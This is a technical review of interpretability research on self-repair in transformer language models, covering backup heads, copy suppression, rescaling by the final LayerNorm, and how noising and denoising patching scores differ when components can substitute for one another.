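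The original study covers one language model and one kind of prompt. Similar recovery occurs elsewhere, including in models that make predictions from tables of data. In *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), intervening on a layer immediately lowered performance in some of these models, but performance recovered in later layers. One of them, TabPFN(2.5), typically did not recover from interventions on its early layers, so compensation at one depth does not guarantee it at another.

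McGrath and colleagues also leave open whether the same heads compensate in different contexts. Layer 20 responded in both examples they show, but two selected examples can't settle this. A researcher who ablates the primary heads on each task risks overclaiming reuse if the same substitutes keep appearing, and missing reuse if the substitutes differ.

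## Self-repair on ordinary text and the dispute over its cause

Researchers found backup heads and the Hydra effect on prompts built around a single behavior, so neither finding shows how much a model compensates on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda measured this by ablating one attention head at a time on samples of training data, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They found self-repair in all three families, using the term to include reduced erasure, and traced it to more than one cause. Researchers have since questioned whether any component takes over the function of an ablated one at all. This matters for reuse because a head that appears to compensate on two tasks may normally do something quite different on both.

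### Repair of single heads

Their main case is Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, run on 1 million tokens of The Pile, its own training dataset. At each token, Rushing and Nanda recorded how much a head contributed directly to the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit again. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

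where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution. This is the total effect minus the direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5, its replacement contributes nothing and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Most heads contribute substantially on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all text would mostly reflect tokens where the head does little. To compare heads and models, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct contribution was largest, which leaves 20,000 tokens per head in Pythia-1B. Their results describe each head's behavior on those tokens, not its average behavior across all text.

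On these tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average, so removing a head still lowered the logit of the correct token a little. The amount of repair varied between heads, and Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule such as 70% repair for all late heads.

Repair also varied widely from token to token for the same head. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 20.6 and 22.11 showed repair on average, but on single tokens the repair could be far smaller or far larger than the head's contribution. When it was larger, the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. For head 20.14, large direct contributions had no clear relation to the change in the logit. They suggest that the network may repair the loss of such a head almost completely.

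Their measure can also be negative for a helpful head if removing it makes later components perform worse. They regard this as breakage and did not study it further. But an average over prompts combines breakage with repair, so a value near zero can mean that later components didn't respond or that they responded in opposite directions on different prompts.

### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

Pythia-1B runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, so no other head or MLP layer comes after a head in the last layer. Some of these last-layer heads still showed self-repair. The only remaining step that could have caused it was the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its size before the model computes the logits.

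Components often push the stream in similar directions, so removing one usually makes the stream smaller. S then falls, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and "logit" is the correct token's original logit. Suppose again that the head contributes 0.5, its replacement contributes nothing, and S/S′ is 1.02. If the original logit was 10, it changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. If the original logit was 2, the change is −0.47. The head contributes the same amount in both cases, but its ablation score is a third lower on the prompt with the higher logit. Two tasks could therefore appear to depend on a head to different degrees just because the model is more confident on one of them.

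Rushing and Nanda checked the direction of this effect on a head in Pythia-160M that shows it clearly. On the selected tokens, S/S′ was above one in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling explains possibly 30% of self-repair, but this number is hard to interpret. The calculation divides the repair from rescaling by the head's direct contribution, not by the total repair. If total repair restores 60% of a head's contribution and rescaling restores 30% of it, the calculation gives 30%, even though rescaling accounts for half of the repair. The calculation also limits each token's value to between 0% and 100%. Rushing and Nanda warn in an appendix that the result could therefore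 mean instead that rescaling exceeds the head's whole contribution on about 30% of tokens. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists and matters, not as a precise share.

In this kind of repair, rescaling amplifies whatever the other components were already contributing, including their support for wrong tokens, but no component takes over the head's function.

### Erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues had seen late MLP layers lower the answer's logit less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. They ablated a late head and measured how much each neuron in the last MLP layer changed its direct contribution to the correct token's logit. The neuron with the largest repair on a given token usually lowered that logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call such neurons erasure neurons and the weakening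 of their effect anti-erasure.

A few neurons could account for much of the repair. In the last MLP layer of Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of head 30.8's contribution on more than 40% of the selected tokens. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in such a layer also changed slightly, with increases and decreases that largely canceled out.

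The neurons that responded most also differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens with the most self-repair and listed the ten neurons that contributed most to the repair on each. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens. This partly answers whether the same components compensate in different contexts, which the Chinchilla results left open. Different neurons often compensate in different contexts, so a list of compensating neurons from one task is a poor guide to which neurons will compensate in another.

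### Copy suppression

Attention heads can reduce their opposition too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, one of the two negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. They describe its behavior in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
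2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

McDougall and colleagues tested this account on general web text by removing everything the head did except copy suppression. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. This is unusually good evidence that the head has a single role, because it does not come from one narrow task.

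The same behavior produces self-repair on indirect object prompts. Without the name movers, head 10.7 has much less to suppress, so "Mary" loses their support but also escapes most of the opposition. McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's contribution before the ablation (x) and after it (y), and calculated its share of the repair as

share of component c = (y_c − x_c) / sum over later components of (y − x)

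Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers, together account for 39%. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of this to copy suppression, because the name movers fully determine what both heads do on this task.

Something else must explain the other 61%. The backup heads account for part of it, and McDougall and colleagues conclude that these heads work by a qualitatively different mechanism.

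### The case for recruitment

One explanation for backup heads is that later components do a task when earlier ones have not done it. Rushing and Nanda propose a speculative version, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a provisional answer that each layer refines. Several heads can do a task such as copying a name. The earliest one does it and probably writes a signal to the stream that the task is complete. If a researcher ablates that head, the stream still indicates that the task is needed, and a later head does it.

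They support this with an experiment on the indirect object task. They gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy names. The backups also copied names on some ordinary text without any ablation. But the hypothesis does not fit every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda had the informal impression that the model does not repair the loss of previous token heads or induction heads, perhaps because it needs these heads on nearly every prompt.

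### The case for standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that appear to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the primary signal in the intact model, and that the ablation only releases this opposition rather than recruiting them. They also point out that deletion is a poor test, because it compares only the model with and without the deleted component, and so cannot distinguish another component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the signal it receives.

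They therefore varied the signal in steps. Four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, classified statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

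The strength of the core's signal is λ. Let m be the midpoint between the core neuron's activations on a statement and on its partner, and let Δ be the partner's activation minus the statement's own. Setting the neuron to the value v then gives

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving the neuron at 6 gives λ = 1, the intact model. Setting it to 4 gives λ = 0, where it indicates neither verdict, and setting it to 2 gives λ = −1, where it indicates the wrong one. Zero ablation, which sets the activation to 0, gives λ = −2, so it reverses the signal at twice the normal strength rather than just removing it.

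At each λ, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement and recorded how far the logit difference between the right and wrong verdicts fell. A positive contribution E means that the component supports the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Their law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

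where "own" is the component's contribution when the core gives no information about the verdict, and γ is the change in its contribution for each unit of core signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

For neuron 8972 in layer 23 of the Llama model, own is −0.015 and γ is −0.032, which gives:

| State of the core | λ | Contribution of the neuron |
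|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | −0.047 |
| Neutral | 0 | −0.015 |
| Reversed | −1 | 0.017 |

Making the core neutral raises the neuron's contribution by 0.032. A deletion study would count this as self-repair, although the neuron still opposes the right verdict. It starts to support that verdict only when λ falls below about −0.47, with the core's signal almost half reversed. The amounts are tiny compared with Llama's average logit difference of about 3.9, but some other counterweights are much stronger, including one in Gemma with a γ of −0.65.

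### How well the law fits

Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope γ reliably different from zero. This result is often weaker than it sounds, because the test checked only whether γ differed from zero, not whether a straight line fit the data well. For a few of the 68, a line with a single intercept explained less than 10% of the variation. Allowing separate intercepts for true and false statements improved the fit considerably.

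Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at λ = ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these new points, depending on the model. But the new points lie between the old ones, so other smooth curves could predict them too. Both a quadratic curve and straight segments joining neighboring measurements did better than the single line. Beyond full reversal, most responses leveled off and the law no longer held.

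The results are evidence against a component that stays off until the core's signal is nearly gone and then switches on at one fixed point. They are weaker evidence against a component that switches on at a different point for each prompt. Each measurement is an average over roughly 500 pairs of statements, which could change smoothly even if the component switched at a different λ on each pair.

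In all four models, counterweights and relays responded more strongly when their input weights aligned better with the core's output, which suggests a connection that exists before any experiment. However, the same alignment predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it does not isolate γ.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the circuit's ten heads in later layers followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope. Backups 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response. Head 11.10 had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the core also included head 10.7. All ten heads had reliable slopes when Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference for the contributions, so the count depends on the method.

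### The disagreement about LayerNorm

Rescaling was a rival explanation for these results, so Ahmad and colleagues estimated how much of the response it could produce. Their upper estimate is 4.5%, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures measure different things.

The 4.5% comes from three selected neurons in three models, under an extreme intervention that pushed the core's signal well past full reversal. For λ between −1 and 1, the estimate was at most 0.6%. The interventions replaced activations instead of deleting them, so the residual stream did not generally shrink, and in two of the models it grew on true statements. Ahmad and colleagues say their estimate does not apply to deletion. Rushing and Nanda's result for ordinary ablations therefore stands, with the reservations about its exact size.

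### What "counterweight" covers

The evidence for standing opposition comes from one task, with the answer at a single position. Ahmad and colleagues also preselected components whose weights showed that they raise or lower the logits of words related to truth or falsity. This search works well for finding components that directly promote or suppress a verdict, but it would miss a backup that works through intermediate steps. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network. The law would also be difficult to apply to ordinary text, because λ requires a matched partner and most text has none.

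A more basic difficulty is that a negative γ does not by itself mean that a component opposes the right answer. It means that the component gives the answer less support when the core's signal is stronger. Whether it opposes the answer in the intact model depends on own + γ, its contribution at λ = 1. Three of the published counterweights differ on exactly this point:

| Component | own | γ | Intact (λ = 1) | Neutral core (λ = 0) |
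|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, neuron 8972 in layer 23 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, neuron 4907 in layer 24 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 |
| Mistral, part of head 22.20 | 0.302 | −0.083 | 0.219 | 0.302 |

These values are averages over true and false statements. The Llama neuron opposes the right verdict in the intact model. The part of head 22.20 already supports the right verdict and supports it more when the core is neutral. Neuron 4907 contributes almost nothing until the core loses its signal, and most researchers would call that a backup. Ahmad and colleagues could reply that nothing switched on, because the neuron's own support was always present and the core's influence canceled it. For this neuron the dispute is largely about wording, because both descriptions predict the same measurements.

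The GPT-2 results have the same ambiguity. One of the seven counterweights, head 10.0, is itself a name mover and normally supports the right name. The backups as a group also make a small positive contribution in the intact model. So the finding that all seven are counterweights is compatible with several of them normally doing a little of what the name movers do. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their results do not rule out components that are unconnected to the primary signal in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

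### Both kinds of repair in one model

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated several sources of repair on indirect object prompts. In GPT-2 XL, they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference, made up as follows:

- 0.32 came from copy suppression heads that opposed the name less.
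- 0.51 came from the net change in all other heads and MLP layers.
- The remaining 0.14 or so came from the final normalization.

Reduced copy suppression thus accounts for about a third of the repair, not far from the 39% in GPT-2 Small. But the 0.51 includes heads that were already retrieving the name, and would also include any MLP layer whose negative contribution merely shrank, so it does not measure recruitment.

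Copy suppression normally lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so weakening it can raise the logit difference far more in the smaller model. Gupta and colleagues compared the two models when the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. Pythia-410M recovered slightly more than this, while Pythia-12B still lost about 0.38. An explanation that works for GPT-2 Small may therefore account for only a small part of self-repair in a larger model.

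### What turns on the dispute for reuse

Suppose a researcher ablates the primary heads on two tasks and finds that the same later head contributes 0.3 more on each. This doesn't establish that both tasks share a backup for the primary heads' job, because the increase is the same whether the head's contribution rises from −0.4 to −0.1, from 0 to 0.3, or from 0.5 to 0.8. In the first case, the head normally opposes the answer on both tasks. It may well be reused, but for suppression, so it would be wrong to count it as a shared copying head. In the second case, the head shows an ability that the intact model does not use on either task. The head already supports the answer on both tasks only in the third case, and even then the researcher has to check that it does so in the same way.

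Head 10.7, for example, would probably appear among the compensating heads on any task where the primary heads copy a word from earlier in the text. That recurrence would support the account of McDougall and colleagues, in which the head suppresses copying in general, but it would not show that the head is a spare copier.

The variation between prompts that Rushing and Nanda found can create the opposite problem by making equal use look unequal. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit on every prompt of two tasks. On some prompts self-repair adds back 0.1 after ablation, so the logit falls by 0.4. On others it adds back 0.6, so the logit rises by 0.1. If prompts with little repair make up 80% of one task and 20% of the other, the average drop in the logit is 0.30 on the first task and zero on the second. This difference comes from the mix of prompts, so testing more prompts in the same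 proportions would not remove it.

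## What a patching score measures when components can substitute

Most evidence for compensation so far comes from removing a component and recording how others respond, but substitution also affects scores in ordinary patching experiments. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that noising and denoising the same component measure different quantities, and that the gap between them is the part of the component's effect that depends on the rest of the model. Most researchers who build circuits use only noising, so their comparison of two tasks can be wrong even if they run every experiment correctly.

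### Four runs of the model

A researcher can run the model on either a clean or a corrupted prompt and set one component's output to its value from either prompt, which gives four combinations. Later components recompute their outputs in every run.

| Run | Prompt the model reads | Source of the component's output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean prompt |
| Noised | Clean | Corrupted prompt |
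| Denoised | Corrupted | Clean prompt |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted prompt |

If Y is the logit difference in each run, then:

NIE = Y(clean) − Y(noised)

PIE = Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted)

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(clean) − Y(noised) − Y(denoised) + Y(corrupted)

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is what the model loses when only this component has information from the corrupted prompt. It is the total effect defined earlier, with the sign reversed. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is what the component's clean output adds when the rest of the model has the corrupted prompt. The interaction effect (INT) is positive if the component matters more when the rest of the model has the clean prompt, and negative if it matters less. These names are not standard. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, defined it as the quantity called PIE here.

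INT belongs neither to the component alone nor to the rest of the model alone. The full gap between the two prompts splits into three parts:

Y(clean) − Y(corrupted) = PIE + [Y(noised) − Y(corrupted)] + INT

The term in brackets is what the rest of the model achieves while this component stays corrupted. A noising score includes all of INT in the component's contribution, while a denoising score includes none.

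The decomposition comes from epidemiology, where researchers ask how much of an exposure's effect on a disease passes through an intermediate condition. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the interaction with the same four terms. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) contrast two simplified cases. The first is a pure indirect effect, in which high radiation exposure damages the gonads and the damage causes infertility even after the exposure ends. The second is a positive interaction. Acid reflux inflames the esophagus, but the inflammation can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues, because it heals when the reflux stops. Denoising is like giving someone the intermediate condition without the exposure, so it would detect the first effect and miss the second.

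In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past every component, so there is always another route with which a component can interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues express the size of the interaction as

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that reaches the same point by other routes, and H̄ is the average curvature of the logit difference between the four runs. INT is zero if either change is zero, or if the two changes have effects that simply add up. It can be large if the prompts differ a lot and later layers respond nonlinearly.

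### When either component is enough, and when the output needs both

Suppose components A and B each send a signal of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows the four runs for A under three rules for combining the signals. B's scores are the same by symmetry.

| | Either is enough: max(A, B) | Both are necessary: min(A, B) | Signals add: A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
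| Noised | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NIE (noising) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PIE (denoising) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| INT | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two columns are the OR and AND gates from the introduction. The two directions give A the same score only in the third column, where the signals add.

Real components rarely behave like perfect gates. Mueller notes that the same problem arises when a later component saturates, so that a second signal adds little to the first. If the output is A + B but cannot exceed 1.2, noising A lowers it from 1.2 to 1, while denoising A raises it from 0 to 1. INT is −0.8. The noising score is above zero, but a cutoff of, say, 0.5 would still exclude both components from the circuit.

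### The same component on two tasks

Now let task 1 use the rule max(A, B), and let task 2 use A alone.

| | Noising score | Denoising score |
|---|---|---|
| A on task 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B on task 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A on task 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B on task 2 | 0 | 0 |

A sends the same signal on both tasks, and the only difference is that task 1 has a substitute for it. A researcher who relies on noising therefore finds A only on task 2 and wrongly concludes that the tasks share nothing. In this case, denoising finds A on both tasks.

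The error can look more convincing if the researcher uses a greedy search, which tests components in sequence and discards each one that seems unnecessary. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain how the result of such a search depends on the order of testing. If the search tests A first on task 1, it discards A because B is still there, then keeps B because B has become indispensable. If it tests B first on task 2, it keeps A instead. The researcher ends up with two circuits that reproduce the behavior perfectly and have no component in common. If the search had tested B first on both tasks, it would have kept A both times and the overlap would have been complete.

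Denoising can cause the same kind of error. If task 1 requires both A and B but task 2 requires only A, denoising A alone restores performance on task 2 but not on task 1, so A's role in task 1 is missed. Neither noising nor denoising is therefore safe for comparing tasks unless the researcher already knows how the components combine.

Mueller argues that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, noising would consistently miss particular kinds of component, and averaging over many pairs of tasks would not correct the bias.

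### Suppressed scores in the indirect object circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts. Each corrupted prompt used the same template as the clean one but had three new, unrelated names. The table shows some of the heads, with their ranks among all 144.

| Head | Class | PIE | INT | NIE | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
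|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 10.6 | Backup | 0.309 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 5 | 15 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 0.257 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 6 | 21 |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
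| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |

The four backups in the table are the ones that most resemble name movers. Noising pushes all of them down the ranking, although three would still rank in the top 26, the size of the published circuit. The effect on the name movers is more serious. Corrupting head 9.6, one of the three main copying heads, improves the model's performance on average, so ranking heads by noising would place it third from the bottom.

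A negative INT does not always indicate backup. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have a negative INT, although their effects hardly depend on the name movers. Head 11.2, which goes from harmful to helpful without the name movers, has an INT of only 0.002. INT measures a head's interaction with everything else that differs between the prompts, and interactions with different heads can cancel out.

Copy suppression probably contributes to the negative values too. Denoising a name mover makes its output favor "Mary" in a run whose prompt does not contain that name. Head 10.7 then has no earlier "Mary" to attend to, so it should suppress the name mover's support for that name less than it does in the clean run. This would make PIE larger than NIE even if no other head could copy the name. PIE also varies a lot across prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the circuit's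 26 heads.

### How the choice of prompts changes the ranking

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by each score and calculated the rank correlation to see how often the two directions disagree. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
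| Indirect object | The two names swapped | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | Two-digit year ending | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the corrupted prompt, the first year ends in 01, so almost any continuation gives a later year.

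The two rankings correlate highly when the prompts are very similar, as the formula for INT predicts, but either ranking can still be incomplete. When the corrupted indirect object prompt swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so patching heads that detect repetition changes little. Noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. When the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names instead, noising ranks one of them, head 5.5, second. Whether the two versions agree is therefore unrelated to whether the model uses induction heads.

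Researchers usually design the corrupted prompts for each task separately, which can affect evidence for component reuse. If the corrupted prompts swap two names in one task and replace all the names in the other, a head that works the same way on both tasks could rank near the top on one and far down on the other. The overlap between the two tasks' top-ranked heads would then depend partly on how similar the researchers made the prompts.

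Artificial benchmarks reveal little of this problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into a model's weights, because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 such models. Tracr stores each variable separately, so most effects add up. A method could therefore do well on these models even if it fails when components can substitute for each other.

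### Why denoising alone also fails

In the rankings above, denoising puts the name movers and the backups that resemble them near the top, but it misses most of the circuit's early stages, so it can't simply replace noising. The nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads all rank in the top 26 under noising. Only one of them, head 5.5, remains there under denoising, at rank 19.

Duplicate token heads send later heads the position of the repeated name. If a researcher restores only a duplicate token head's output, the rest of the model still processes a prompt with three unrelated names. Even if later heads used the position signal correctly, they could only steer the name movers toward one of those names, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would hardly change.

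Heimersheim and Nanda describe a simpler case, an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the head has no effect because the second word is still wrong. Denoising the neuron fully restores "Prize" because the neuron's clean output already reflects the word the head copied.

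Denoising therefore gives higher scores to components near the end of a circuit. In GPT-2 Small, the twelve heads with the highest PIE on the indirect object task are all in layers 7 to 10. Denoising would make two tasks look unrelated if they share an early stage, such as detecting a repeated word, but produce their answers with different heads. It would also overstate the similarity between tasks that share only the final copying step.

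Mueller recommends keeping a component if ablating it harms the behavior or injecting it produces the behavior. This would recover both the substitutes and the early heads. But it also gives every component two chances to qualify, so it would probably produce more false positives unless the cutoffs are stricter.

### Patching several components together

Scores for single components do not predict what happens when a researcher patches several at once. For components A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a further term, the cross-interaction:

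xINT(A, B) = effect of noising both − effect of noising A − effect of noising B

The sign of xINT is the reverse of what one might expect from INT. If either component is enough to produce the output, noising both does damage of 1 and noising either alone does none, so xINT is 1. If the output needs both, noising either alone does as much damage as noising both. The joint damage is then 1 and the separate effects add up to 2, so xINT is −1.

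In the greater-than task, most cross-interactions among the first few MLPs are negative, but MLP 2 has positive ones with MLP 1 and MLP 3. Earlier researchers described these layers as a chain in which most rely on those before them, which would make every cross-interaction negative. Ablating MLP 1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects, which suggests that the layers' functions partly overlap.

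Cross-interactions can also make a larger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. On the indirect object task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of different groups of heads with their values from the corrupted prompts:

| Heads replaced | Drop in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

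Replacing all the heads did less damage than replacing the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 other heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is corrupted, they push the model toward the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.1. A researcher who labels these heads unimportant or harmful on one task and helpful on another may therefore be comparing two states of the model rather than two functions of the heads.

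### Single and joint ablation in sorting transformers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports a much larger gap between single and joint ablation. Ye trained ten small transformers to sort sequences of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer ones. Each model had four layers, and each layer had four attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 20 components. Ye examined whether the size of a component's gradient predicts the damage from ablating it. The gradient measures how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in the component's weights. On sorting, gradient size predicted the damage poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.27.

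Ye uses the term "Gradient Bloats" for components that rank much higher by gradient than by ablation damage. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one model, the single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. He concludes that the components form a redundant circuit in which each can compensate for the others.

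Ye's claim that the joint damage is 14 times what the single ablations predict compares the joint drop with the average single drop, not with the sum of the single drops. He does not state how many components each joint ablation included. His counts average 3.5 attention heads of this type per model, so if their effects added up, the expected drop would be about 11 points. Even with all four MLP layers included, it would be only about 23 points. The joint drop is therefore still larger than expected, but probably by a factor of two to four. The result also varies between models. In one, the joint drop was 14 points, less than twice the average single drop of 9.

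The accuracy measure could produce part of the gap even without redundancy. Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole sequence was right. If the correct number leads its nearest rival by 3 logits, and each of two ablations reduces the lead by 2, either ablation alone leaves the answer unchanged but both together change it, even though their effects on the logits just add up. Repeating the experiment with logit differences would show how much of the damage comes from substitution. The single scores are also low partly because Ye chose components that ranked low on them.

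### Combining both directions

Chen and colleagues use the disagreement between noising and denoising to work out how connections combine. They build one circuit with each method and then compare the two:

- AND connections appear only in the noising circuit.
- OR connections appear only in the denoising circuit.
- ADDER connections, whose effects add up, appear in both.

They first checked this on a one-layer transformer with two heads that each add 1 to a total x. An output of max(0, x − 1) makes an AND gate, and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) makes an OR gate. For an ADDER, the output is max(0, x) and one head adds 1.5 instead of 1. With noising, all three circuit-finding methods they tested found both heads of the AND gate and the ADDER. On the OR gate, two methods found only one head, and which one they found depended on the search order or the random starting values. The third method, which uses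 gradients to estimate each connection's effect while all the others remain in place, found neither head. With denoising, the results for AND and OR were reversed.

In the two-task example, this procedure would label A's connection OR on task 1 and ADDER on task 2. The researcher would see that both tasks use A but only task 1 has a substitute for it, which a single overlap figure cannot show.

Chen and colleagues then applied the procedure to GPT-2 Small. On the indirect object task, the OR connections into a head came almost entirely from heads of a single class. For example, several induction heads feed the same S-inhibition head. AND connections usually came from different classes. Wang and colleagues had assigned the classes by other means, so the pattern is fairly good support for their labels.

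Across three tasks, removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found with noising alone, so the combined search had captured more of what the model relies on. But with two of the three methods, the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so faithfulness scores again didn't show that noising alone had missed something.

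The combined circuits also varied less when Chen and colleagues repeated the search 30 times with different random seeds. For the method that learns which connections to keep, circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object task differed from one another by about 90 fewer connections on average. Some of this reduction may come from averaging the results of the two directions, which they did for this method, because averaging tends to reduce random variation.

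The main weakness is that the labels depend on the cutoff the researcher chooses for each circuit. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, the procedure will label as AND many weak ADDER connections that the denoising circuit leaves out. Chen and colleagues address this by giving both circuits the same number of connections. In a test with a noising circuit of 100 connections, this kept errors at a level they considered acceptable, but equal size is not guaranteed to be right for every task. A connection labeled AND on one task and ADDER on another may therefore play the same role in both, with the labels differing only because it fell just below the cutoff for one of the circuits.

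Even a perfect combination of the two directions would miss a fully dormant backup. The OR gate assumes that both components send their signal in the clean run, but a dormant backup sends nothing while the primary head works. It also sends nothing on the corrupted prompt, because the relevant information is missing. Its output is the same in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, and NIE, PIE and INT are all zero. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a head unrelated to the task. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to remove the primary head and then measure again, as Gong and colleagues do with conditional co-ablation.

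## Indirect objects and colored objects: one circuit for two tasks

The best-known claim of component reuse comes from Merullo and colleagues. They reported in 2023 that GPT-2 Medium uses about 78% of the same attention heads for two seemingly unrelated tasks, identifying indirect objects and answering a question about the colors of objects. They found the heads by path patching, which removes some of the distortions of ordinary noising but still misses dormant backups. In an appendix, they repeated part of the comparison on two larger models and found that the leading heads overlapped much less, although several kept their roles.

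### The two tasks

Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads (16 in each of its 24 layers), because GPT-2 Small did poorly on the color task. They therefore first had to find the indirect object circuit again in the larger model. GPT-2 Medium gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on all 1,000 indirect object prompts.

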